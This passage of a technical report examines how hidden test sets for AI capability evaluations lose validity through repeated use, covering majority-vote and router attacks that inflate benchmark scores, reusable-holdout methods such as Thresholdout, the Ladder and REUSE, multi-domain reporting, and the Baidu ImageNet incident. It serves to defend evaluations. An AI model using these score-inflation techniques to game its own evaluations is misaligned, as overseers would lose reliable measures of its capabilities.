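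More computing power would not necessarily protect the task set. Dwork and colleagues describe a method that can answer nearly exponentially many queries, but it runs too slowly to be practical for complex data. Steinke and Ullman also prove that even unlimited computing power is not enough when each item can hold around n² bits. For a 200-task set, ignoring constants, that is 40,000 bits per task, or about five kilobytes. A programming task with a few files attached is often larger.

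### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

Organisers of public contests have usually relied on a simpler defence, limiting submissions. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest in labelling photographs, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had got round the limit by creating multiple accounts.

A second ImageNet statement (2 June 2015) identified the group as a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, while the rule would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March.

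The organisers said the team could have gained an advantage by picking the best of many very similar systems by their test scores, which is selection bias, and by using the test data to decide what to work on next, which is adaptation. They did not accuse the team of anything like the majority-vote attack. They said its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months.

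The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. If 200 unrelated systems with a true error rate of 4.6% were tested on 50,000 to 100,000 images, the best score would be roughly 0.2 points better than the true rate by chance, which is about the size of Baidu's lead over Google. But chance affects the scores of very similar systems in mostly the same way, so selecting the best score probably explains only part of the lead.

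The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

A submission limit works only if the people running the test know who is submitting. Even when everyone obeys the limit, each reported score can reveal a little more about the hidden tasks. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) therefore recommends judging contestants only on test items for which the organisers have never reported a score.

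### Long, expensive tasks

The majority-vote attack suits a quiz that is quick to run, but a calibration set for AI agents may consist of jobs, such as repairing a large program, that take hours and have no yes/no answer.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. At $5 per task, 100 submissions to a 200-task set cost $100,000, and a keeper would probably ask questions long before the hundredth submission.

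The developer also cannot get half marks by guessing, because a random attempt at repairing a program almost always fails. Reversing a failed repair does not produce a working one either. Feldman and colleagues show that even with simple labels, an attacker in the worst case needs at least m times as many queries, up to a constant factor, to get the same gain with m equally likely answers as with two. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries, even though it started from a good model and used that model's guesses to narrow down the answers. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident.

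However, a developer with two working models can recreate the yes/no choice. Suppose each model passes 80 of the 200 tasks, with 50 in common. Each then passes 30 tasks that the other fails. The developer builds a router, a program that sends each task to one model or the other by an arbitrary fixed rule. On the 60 tasks where the models differ, the router's choice amounts to a yes/no guess. After 100 such routers, a majority vote should choose correctly on about 51 of the 60. This raises the score from 40% to about 50%, but the score on fresh tasks would still be 40%.

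Allouah and Duchi tried this on four public language-model benchmarks. They fixed the random rules before looking at the tasks to be attacked, and only the final router used any feedback. Even when the attacker learned a score only if it set a new record, the final router came first on the reused tasks, but not on held-out ones, in between 0.8% and 76% of trials, depending on the benchmark. It never came first on the held-out tasks. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, which was affordable only because the researchers could compute every router's score from stored results without running a model. (Reporting several scores per submission made the attack more effective.)

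An agent's results also vary from run to run, which weakens the attack because a developer can only exploit tasks whose results repeat. But this noise may not be enough to stop it. In the earlier example of a model with an even chance on 80 of its 200 tasks, the score varied by only about 2.2 points between runs, and Blum and Hardt's attack works despite errors of up to 7 points.

Selection bias doesn't require any of this and affects any kind of task. Expensive tasks can make it worse, because keepers can afford fewer of them. On a set of 50 tasks, the best of ten independent variants, each with a true pass rate of 40%, should score about 51%. Adaptive overfitting also gets worse with fewer tasks, because the gain from voting depends on the ratio of submissions to tasks. Ten submissions to a 20-task set can do about as much damage as 100 submissions to a 200-task set.

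## What do reusable-holdout methods do, and how many uses do they allow?

A reusable holdout is a hidden test set that developers can reach only through a procedure that limits what each answer reveals. The keeper runs every submitted system on the tasks but replaces the exact score with a less informative answer, such as a blurred score or a yes or no. The best-known procedures have proven guarantees that hold whatever strategy a developer uses, but those guarantees are very weak for a set of 200 tasks.

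### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a procedure called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The procedure needs two sets of examples from the same source: a training set that the developer can study freely, and a holdout that only the keeper sees. A keeper of AI tasks could write 400 tasks, publish a random half as a practice set, and hide the other 200. The keeper also picks a threshold, say 4 points, and a budget, say ten failed comparisons. Each time a developer submits a system, the keeper does the following:

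1. Compute the system's score on the practice set and on the hidden set.
2. Add a little random noise to the threshold, and check whether the two scores differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, report the practice score, which the developer already knows.
4. If they do, report the hidden score with random noise added, and take one off the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose a system passes 46% of the practice tasks and 44% of the hidden ones. The method reports 46% to the developer, who learns only that the hidden score is close to that. If the system had passed 60% of the practice tasks, the method would have reported the 44% with noise added, and the budget would have dropped to nine.

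A comparison that finds agreement uses none of the budget because it reveals so little. In a companion paper in *Science*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) add that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden examples, provided that the number of failed comparisons grows no faster than the square of the number of hidden examples.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They gave a simulated analyst 20,000 examples, half for training and half as the holdout. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those that showed the same correlation in the holdout, and combined 500 of them into a predictor. With an ordinary holdout, the predictor scored over 63% on both halves.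 Checking each attribute against the holdout had selected the ones that matched it by luck. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points.

In a second experiment in the *Science* paper by Dwork and colleagues, 20 of the attributes carried a weak but real signal. The analyst still found a good predictor using Thresholdout, so the method had not simply prevented learning. Both experiments used 10,000 hidden examples, fifty times as many as the keeper's 200 tasks.

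### Why noise helps

Thresholdout's guarantee rests on differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure meets the standard if changing any one record changes the probability of every possible answer by at most a small factor. Here the records are the tasks. If replacing task 117 with another task hardly changes the keeper's likely answers, a developer can't learn much about task 117 from them, and a system built on those answers can't fit task 117 much better than a fresh task.

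Slowing the majority-vote attack can take a lot of noise. The attacker needs to know only whether each set of random answers scored above or below 50%, and on 200 questions these scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the keeper adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 points, the attacker often misjudges whether a set scored above or below 50% and needs five times as many submissions to get the same result. After 100 submissions, the vote gets about 60% of the questions right instead of 71%. The noise also throws everyone else's scores off by about 7 points.

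A large set mostly avoids this problem. In a set of 10,000 tasks, each task is worth only a hundredth of a percentage point, so a small amount of noise can hide its effect on the score. In a set of 200, each is worth half a percentage point, which takes much more noise to hide.

The theorem behind Thresholdout therefore doesn't help a keeper with a small set of tasks. Suppose the keeper wants to answer 100 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence. The theorem requires noise on the scale of 0.012 points for each hidden score, about a fortieth of the 0.5 points that one task is worth in a set of 200. Even with a budget of one failed comparison, it requires about 760 hidden tasks times an unspecified constant.

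A keeper could choose the settings by judgement instead, but a model's scores on the practice and hidden sets would still differ by chance. For a model with a true pass rate of 40%, the difference between its scores on two sets of 200 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points. A threshold of 4 points would flag about 40% of such models by chance. A threshold of 10 points would flag only about 4%, but the reported score could then be 10 points away from the hidden one.

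The practice tasks are also public, so developers may train on them. A model that scores 70% on the practice set and 40% on the hidden set will almost certainly fail the comparison, and ten such models would use up the budget.

### Splitting the tasks instead

The keeper could also divide the hidden tasks into parts and use each part once. In theory, noisy answers need far fewer tasks than splitting does for a long series of queries. But Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, say that the theory had had little impact on practice, largely because its guarantees beat simple splitting only on enormous datasets. Their proof considerably reduces the dataset size needed.

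For 200 tasks, splitting the set between queries is clearly better than adding noise to the scores. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) derives a tighter guarantee for scores with added noise. At 95% confidence, it gives a margin of about 49 points for a single query, even with the best choice of noise. An exact score for a system fixed in advance has a margin of 9.6 points. Splitting the set gives a margin of 14.8 points for two queries and 22.5 points for four.

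### The Ladder

In Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the keeper sets a step size, say 2 points. If a new system beats the best announced score by more than the step, the keeper announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the keeper repeats the old best score. If the best announced score is 40%, the keeper announces 40% after a system scores 41.5%, but 44% after one scores 43.5%.

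A developer learns very little from a submission that fails to set a record. With 2-point steps, there can be at most about 50 records before the announced score reaches 100%. Someone submitting random guesses sets far fewer, because each record makes the next harder to achieve. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 labels, a version of the majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder gained no more than chance would explain.

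With k submissions and n tasks, the announced best score is very likely to be within a constant multiple of this distance from the true best:

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions has little effect on the Ladder's error bound, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Under the majority-vote attack, by contrast, the error of exact scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions. But the Ladder's bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many tasks. For 50 submissions to a 10,000-task set, the full bound gives a margin of about 15 points at 95% confidence. For a 200-task set, the margin is about 56 points, which is too wide to be useful.

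The Ladder may well do better in practice than its proven guarantee. Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets its own step size based on how much two systems' results differ across the test items. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed, with only a few systems in the top ten swapping places. This test shows that the Ladder does ordinary contestants no harm, but it doesn't show that they needed it, because little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

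### Counting the possible answers

The Ladder's proof works by counting the answers that a developer could have received. The same argument applies to any kind of feedback.

Suppose that everything the developer hears from the keeper can take only N forms. For each form, one could in principle write down, before anybody draws the hidden tasks, which system the developer would build in response. This gives a list of N systems that do not depend on the tasks, so the earlier bound for k systems fixed in advance, 2k · exp(−2ε²n), applies with N in place of k. Setting it equal to δ, the failure probability that the keeper will accept, and solving for the margin ε gives

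ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

This is called a description-length bound because it depends on the number of bits needed to record the feedback. Each yes/no answer adds one bit, which doubles N. The table shows the margin for the final system, with δ at 5%.

| Yes/no answers before the final system | 200 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 13.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 3.3 |
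| 20 | 20.9 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 31.0 | 6.2 |

An exact score on 200 tasks can take 201 values, so it uses up nearly as much as eight yes/no answers.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, combined this bound with a simpler Ladder that tells the developer only whether each system beat the best so far. (In their tests on AI research agents, this feedback led to models about as good as exact scores did.) They allowed 50 queries, stopped after seven improvements, and used 5,000 examples. The first system always counts as an improvement. By the seventh, the history depends only on which six of the other 49 queries were improvements. This gives about 14 million possible histories, far fewer than the 2⁴⁹ sequences that 49 unrestricted yes/no answers could form.

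Bertran and colleagues divided the 5% failure probability equally among the seven improvements. Their margin is 2.4 points for the first system and 4.7 points for the seventh. With 200 tasks, the same calculation gives 11.9 and 23.5 points.

They also give a sharper formula for pass/fail results, which helps most when the score is far from 50%. If the seventh system passes 40% of the 200 tasks, the sharper formula still puts its true pass rate between about 20% and 63%. The keeper would need about 4,400 tasks to reduce the seventh system's margin to 5 points with the simpler formula. At $5 per task, each submission would cost $22,000.

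These calculations cover the worst case, and most developers are not trying to extract the answer key, so a 200-task set may still be useful after ten answers. But a keeper who wants a guarantee can give only a handful of yes/no answers and can draw only coarse conclusions.

The keeper can reduce the number of possible histories by answering less often. The 2017 paper *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* describes queries that come in batches, where each batch can depend only on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose ten systems receive exact scores on the 200 tasks. If the developer hears each score before submitting the next system, the margin for all ten is 36 points. If the keeper releases the scores in two batches of five, the margin falls to 28 points. Batches don't rule out the majority-vote attack, though, because it needs only one large batch of guesses and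 one final submission.

The count, N, must include everything that reaches the developer. If the keeper posts all results publicly, N must include rivals' submissions, because the developer can learn from those as well as its own. Restricting scores also doesn't prevent the hidden data itself from leaking, and Bertran and colleagues note that a model that memorised the data during training bypasses the limit.

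### REUSE

Counting histories can also help a keeper decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that included researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, studied this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They considered a developer who keeps updating an approved algorithm and is told only whether each update passes. With T updates there are 2^T − 1 possible tests, or 1,023 for ten updates. Dividing the permitted error equally among them makes each test very strict, so Feng and colleagues reassigned an approved update's share to later ones. They also accounted for the similarity between successive versions.

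*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, REUSE, for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the developer (or an AI model acting as one) proposes K candidates. The keeper compares each with the current system on the same hidden tasks and promotes at most one. The keeper tells the developer only which candidate it promoted, if any.

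REUSE has an overall error budget α, which is the permitted chance of ever promoting a candidate that is not really better. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison gets

α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion. The power of K counts the possible winners in those rounds, with one more factor of K for the candidates in the current round. The remaining terms divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions so that the total never exceeds α. REUSE uses half of each share to decide whether to promote and the other half to set a lower limit on the improvement. The keeper can record this limit but does not reveal it.

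The promotion test ignores tasks that both systems pass or both fail. Suppose their results differ on 60 of the 200 tasks. If the candidate is no better, it should pass at most about half of these. With α at 5% and one candidate per round, it needs to pass at least 41 of the 60 in the first round, a net gain of 22 tasks, or 11 percentage points. In round ten, after two promotions, it needs to pass 49, a net gain of 19 percentage points.

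Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest true improvement that the test can reliably detect:

√(2d · ln(2/δ)/n)

Here d is the share of tasks on which the systems disagree, and δ is the share of the error budget assigned to that comparison. With 10,000 tasks and the same d, the formula gives 1.7 points in the first round and 2.9 points in round ten.

In an experiment comparing REUSE with other methods, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies data, for 200 rounds. Each method ran 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. A separate set of 50,000 examples was used to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. Under the worst competing method, 20.7% of promotions were not real improvements. REUSE made roughly 270 promotions, and all of them were. Its final systems improved by 7.0 points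 with the smaller evaluation set and 7.2 with the larger one, within 0.04 points of the best competitors.

The experiment shows less clearly whether counting histories was necessary. A simpler rule that divided the error budget equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, without accounting for adaptation, also made no false promotions. With 2,000 examples, however, it was far too cautious, and its final systems improved by only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it gives much more of the budget to the early rounds, when a system usually still has some easy improvements left. Even a rule that tested every candidate at the usual 5% level, with no allowance for repeated testing, made only seven false promotions across all 60 runs.

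### Correcting the winner's score afterwards

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for developers who try many prompts or program settings with the same model and would otherwise report the highest score. SIREN leaves this search unrestricted and is meant to report its result accurately once it is over.

When the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and tests them on questions that the search did not use. It randomly splits these questions in half, uses one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and scores the candidates on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. It estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, which captures random variation in both the final scores and the choice between candidates.

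Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open-weight models. The top candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. Unlike the Ladder and REUSE, SIREN provides an estimate, with a confidence interval, of what a completed search achieved.

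However, the comparison favours SIREN. In these tests it weighted candidates almost equally, giving one that scored 50% only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 40%. SIREN's estimate and the reference value therefore both describe something close to a random choice from the shortlist, whereas most developers would use the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from this difference. The guarantee also applies only if the search has ended. A developer who reads the result and resumes the search starts adapting to the reporting questions as well.

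### A number for every evaluator

Most of these methods provide less information than calibration requires. If a broken grading script gives a reference model 28% when it should score 40%, the evaluator needs to find out that the result is too low. The Ladder would only repeat the best score so far, and REUSE would only report that there had been no improvement.

Rogers and colleagues offer a method called Guess and Check, which gives a number and a margin for every query. The keeper divides the hidden examples into two parts. For each query, the keeper uses the first part to guess an answer and a margin, by any method, and then checks the guess against the second part. If the guess passes, the keeper releases it. If it fails, the keeper releases a rounded score from the second part and checks later guesses more strictly. In one experiment with 30,000 examples, only four of 40,000 queries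 failed the check, although the margin grew from 6 to 17 points. The method began to beat simple splitting at around 2,000 examples, ten times the size of the keeper's set.

A simpler option is to test each system on a few randomly chosen tasks. Blanc (2023) proved in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that this random choice can replace added noise if each answer carries little information. To answer T queries from n tasks, the keeper draws roughly n/√T tasks at random for each query and reports the share passed. For 100 queries to the 200-task set, that is about 20 tasks per query. At $5 per task, a test costs $100 instead of $1,000, and fewer tasks pass through the developer's servers. But for a model that passes 40% of tasks, a score on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only what the developer can learn from the reported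 score, not from seeing the tasks.

So none of these guarantees covers accurate scoring of a long series of new models on a 200-task set. Checking evaluators on a frozen reference model is much easier, because the reference value is always the same. The keeper can tell a thousand evaluators that the answer is 40%, and this still counts as one answer with 201 possible values.

Adding noise to the reference value would mostly be a mistake. In the earlier example, where repeat runs of the reference model vary by 2.2 points, noise with a standard deviation of 5 points would raise the total variation to about 5.5 points. The evaluator could then reliably detect only faults that shift the score by more than about 11 points. If the keeper drew fresh noise for each evaluator, 25 evaluators could also remove most of it by averaging the values they received.

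A better arrangement borrows the comparison step from Thresholdout. The evaluator commits to a score for the reference model, and the keeper says whether that score is within an agreed distance of the reference value. The answer for competent evaluators will nearly always be "yes", so it reveals little. An evaluator told "no" can ask for the size of the error, rounded to the nearest 5 points, which is usually enough to start looking for the fault.

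## What changes when the evaluator reports several scores?

Capability assessments usually report results separately for each domain, such as programming, biology and cyberattacks. Suppose the keeper's 200 tasks cover five domains, with 40 tasks in each. If a model's true pass rate is 40% in every domain, each domain score has a standard error of 7.7 points, and the gap between its best and worst scores will typically be 18 points by chance alone. A developer who reads those scores may try to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. A developer with 20 independent variants of such a model has 100 domain scores to choose from, and the highest should be about 60%.

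### Many ways to be best

Reporting by domain also reveals more about the hidden tasks. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a developer learns something only when a submission sets a record. Among 1,000 systems whose scores differ only by luck, just seven or eight set a record on average. If each system gets five independent scores instead of one, about 270 of the 1,000 could reasonably be called the best so far when they are submitted, because no earlier system beats them on all five.

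Allouah and Duchi worked out what this does to the life of a hidden test set. They describe each system by its profile, the list of its error rates e₁, …, e_d in d domains. A user picks a weight for each domain, with the weights adding up to 1, and the system's overall error rate is

w₁e₁ + … + w_d e_d

After each submission, the evaluator reports only the lowest overall error rate so far, calculated with whatever weights a user has asked for. One example has three systems and two domains, which could be programming and biology.

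| System, in order of arrival | Programming errors | Biology errors | Equal weights | All weight on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, the second system takes the lead by 10 points and the third changes nothing. For a user who cares only about biology, the third system leads by 30 points. An evaluator who supports every weighting therefore has to reveal the third system's score, which a single fixed ranking would have hidden.

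### The theorem

Let n be the number of hidden tasks per domain that the evaluator needs to keep the best score accurate through k submissions, whatever weights users choose. For a fixed (and sufficiently small) error and failure probability, Allouah and Duchi prove that

n = Θ(log k) for any fixed number of domains d

n = Θ(√k) once d ≥ C log k

Here Θ means "grows in proportion to", and C is a constant. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Between the two cases, the number of tasks needed rises exponentially with the number of domains until it reaches the √k level. Giving every submission an accurate score with noise added takes the same number of tasks, so at that level reporting only the leaders no longer saves any. For 1,000 submissions, log k is only about 7, although the unknown constant could make the critical number of domains much higher.

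The proof shows how a developer could force the evaluator to reveal information about the hidden tasks. The developer prepares a series of profiles, each certain to lead under some weighting. It then changes each profile by the same small amount in every domain, and that amount depends on the answer to a question about the hidden tasks. The lead is larger than the change, so the system comes first whatever the answer is. The evaluator has to publish the system's score, and the developer infers the answer from it.

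Announcing only the winner's name doesn't remove the √k penalty. The developer can submit two systems with the same leading profile, one carrying the unknown quantity and the other a value the developer has chosen. The winner's name shows which of the two is larger. The developer can then narrow down the unknown quantity by repeating this with new profiles, using earlier results to choose each value.

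### Frontier capacity and the Frontier Ladder

The damage depends on how many systems can take the lead in turn. Allouah and Duchi call this number the frontier capacity. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of profiles in which each beats all the earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting that the evaluator allows.

With a margin of 1/48, or about 2 points, at most 49 systems can lead in turn on a single score. With 36 domains, each ranked separately, the limit is 1,729. If users can combine the 36 domains however they like, the limit is at least 4,096, because Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of that length. As domains are added, the limit grows linearly for separate rankings and exponentially for free combinations.

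A keeper can therefore test as many domains as it likes and publish one average with fixed weights without further reducing how often it can reuse the tasks. Publishing a few fixed rankings also reduces reuse fairly little. Publishing every domain score for each system reduces it much more, because anyone can reweight the scores.

The Frontier Ladder is an algorithm for evaluators who want to support many weightings anyway. It works as follows:

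1. Start with an imaginary system that fails every task.
2. Score each new submission in every domain, and find the weighting under which it improves most on the stored profiles.
3. Add noise, and check whether the improvement exceeds a threshold. If it doesn't, store nothing.
4. If it does, add noise to each domain score and store the result.
5. Answer every request from the stored profiles alone.

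Step 2 must search all weightings because a system that loses under one user's weights may win under another's. If the evaluator discarded the third system in the table because the current user wanted equal weights, the next user, who wants a system that is good at biology, would get the wrong answer. The noise extends an idea from *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017), which added randomness to the single-score Ladder to improve its guarantee.

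Frontier capacity limits how many profiles the algorithm can store, and so how much it can reveal. But the guarantee requires far more tasks than the 40 per domain that the keeper has. For 100 submissions, five domains, an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 43,000 tasks per domain, even if its unspecified constant has the smallest value allowed.

### The attack on four benchmarks

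The router attack described earlier gives some idea of the practical difference. In that attack, a developer sends each question to one of two models by an arbitrary rule, then takes a majority vote among the rules. Allouah and Duchi ran it on saved results from four language-model benchmarks, with two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the developer saw a router's average only if it set a record. With multi-criteria feedback, the developer saw a router's scores in every domain unless an earlier system was at least as good in all of them and better in one.

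Each of the 250 trials randomly split the questions into a part that the attacker could query repeatedly and a held-out part for checking. The table gives the 90th-percentile gap between the best published score and the best held-out score, and the share of false winners. A false winner is a final router that beats all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Domains | Reused questions | Submissions | Gap, single score | Gap, several scores | False winners, single score | False winners, several scores |
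|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 3.86 points | 6.36 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 7.22 | 10.54 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 2.00 | 4.62 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 3.48 | 11.93 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | | | 4.14 | 8.36 | 48.5% | 95.2% |

HELM Lite shows most clearly why extra scores help the attacker. Under single-score feedback, almost no random router set a record, so the attacker got almost no information to use. Under multi-criteria feedback, it saw the scores of about 13,000 routers. LiveBench, whose reused part is about the size of the keeper's set, was already badly compromised with a single score.

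A stricter rule for publishing scores helped somewhat. On HELM Capabilities, Allouah and Duchi tried revealing a router's scores only if it led by more than half a point under some weighting. The rate of false winners fell to 66.8% with several scores and 8.4% with one. Larger margins reduced it further, but eventually made the published results less accurate by withholding real improvements.

These results don't show that ordinary developers cause such damage, since no company is likely to submit 32,768 systems to a keeper by accident. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains hold up on fresh tasks. Blum and Hardt suggested a popular reason for optimism, that researchers mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best and so behave as if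 they were using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi's work weakens this argument, because clear improvements are no longer rare when there are many notions of best.

### What each kind of report costs

The description-length bound depends only on how many different reports the developer could have received. We can use it to estimate roughly how much each kind of report on the keeper's 200 tasks widens the margin of error. The table gives that margin, at 95% confidence, for the next system's overall score after one report and after ten.

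| Report on each system | Possible reports | Margin after 1 | Margin after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail overall | 2 | 10.5 points | 16.3 points |
| One of five bands overall | 5 | 11.5 | 22.2 |
| Pass or fail in each of five domains | 32 | 13.4 | 31.0 |
| Exact overall score | 201 | 15.0 | 37.7 |
| One of five bands in each domain | 3,125 | 17.1 | 45.9 |
| Exact score in each domain | About 116 million | 23.6 | 68.8 |
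| Result on every task | 2²⁰⁰ | 59.6 | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, but the order is informative. Five yes/no answers, one per domain, cost less than a single exact average. They are also often more useful for safety, since a developer needs different safeguards for a model that is dangerous in biology than for one that is dangerous in cyberattacks. (The margin for any one domain's score is about 2.2 times wider than for the overall score, because it rests on 40 tasks.)

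If an evaluator publishes only an average, readers can't see that a model has gained 20 points in biology and lost 20 in programming. In a calibration check, an average can also hide a grading script that is too lenient in one domain and too strict in another. But an average may discourage gaming if developers are unsure how it will be weighted. Truong and colleagues discuss an economic model in which the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. In that model, a developer who dislikes risk has to spread its effort over several measures.

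A pass/fail result doesn't show how far a model is from the pass mark. If the mark is 40%, a model at 39% gets the same result as one at 5%, and nobody is warned that the next version of the first model will probably pass. Reporting scores in bands gives some warning, but the cutoffs are arbitrary, and a small difference in score can put a model in a different band.

The industry consortium MLCommons uses bands for its AILuminate benchmark, which tests whether chatbots give hazardous answers. Each system gets one of five grades overall and another for each of 12 kinds of hazard (*AILuminate*, 2025). Most grades compare the system's rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Poor" means at least 3 times. The uncertainty in a result can still span several grades, mainly because the automatic grader makes mistakes.

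Coarse feedback may hinder developers less than they fear. Bertran and colleagues tested AI research agents on eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modelling. On every dataset, the agents did at least as well with yes/no feedback as with exact scores. The researchers suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to change a yes/no result. But each agent had only one measure to improve, and its hidden set had at least 5,000 examples.

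### When a developer needs the details

A developer trying to repair a safeguard needs to know exactly how it failed. OpenAI describes getting this kind of detail from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, before and after the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. A grade of "Fair" for resistance to misuse would have done little to help those engineers, and withholding a serious vulnerability to protect a test set would be hard to defend.

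*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for every item, because averages discard the evidence outsiders need to audit a benchmark and to notice contamination and saturation in time. That seems right for public benchmarks, but it would ruin a secret one. In the earlier router example, two models each pass 80 of the 200 tasks, with 50 in common. A developer who gets task-by-task results for both, and can recognise the tasks in its logs, doesn't need voting. It can send each task to a model that passes it and immediately score 55%, while its score on fresh tasks stays at 40%. The keeper can still record results for every task and show them to an auditor who doesn't build models.

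For most other purposes, a practice set can supply the detail. AILuminate has 12,000 practice prompts drawn at random from the same pool as its 12,000 confidential ones. Developers can study their models' failures on the practice prompts as closely as they like, and the confidential prompts are reserved for grading.

If a hidden task exposes a danger that the practice tasks missed, the keeper should give it to the developer and stop counting it. Removing the task changes the score even if the developer does nothing. If a model passes 80 of 200 tasks and the keeper retires 12 that it failed, its score rises from 40% to 42.6%. Any later comparison therefore has to use the same 188 tasks for both systems.

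## Has repeated use made hidden test sets misleading in practice?

Repeated use has mostly not made hidden test sets misleading, as far as anyone has measured, but nearly all the measurements come from test sets with thousands of items. The worst-case formulas imply that a few hundred scores can give a developer a large false gain. Yet researchers have tested far more systems than that on the best-known test sets in machine learning, and higher scores have usually still meant better models.

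### New images for old benchmarks

The most direct way to measure overfitting is to build a second test set like the first and run the same models on both. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Researchers had been tuning models on both for almost ten years. (They didn't even need a test server, because they could download the images and labels they used to measure progress.)

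Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original photo sources and labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images.

| Test set | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
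| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

A drop like this can have three causes:

old score − new score = overfitting to the old images + extra difficulty of the new images + chance

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models lost the least accuracy, even though they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones. For ImageNet, the figure was about 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

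The new images were probably harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost the same as on the original ImageNet. The new images were harder partly because the team tried to match them to the old ones by how often people agreed that an image showed its label, but didn't correct for noise in its estimates of those rates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again and corrected for the noise, which left only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Overfitting and other differences between the two sets may each account for some of the remainder.

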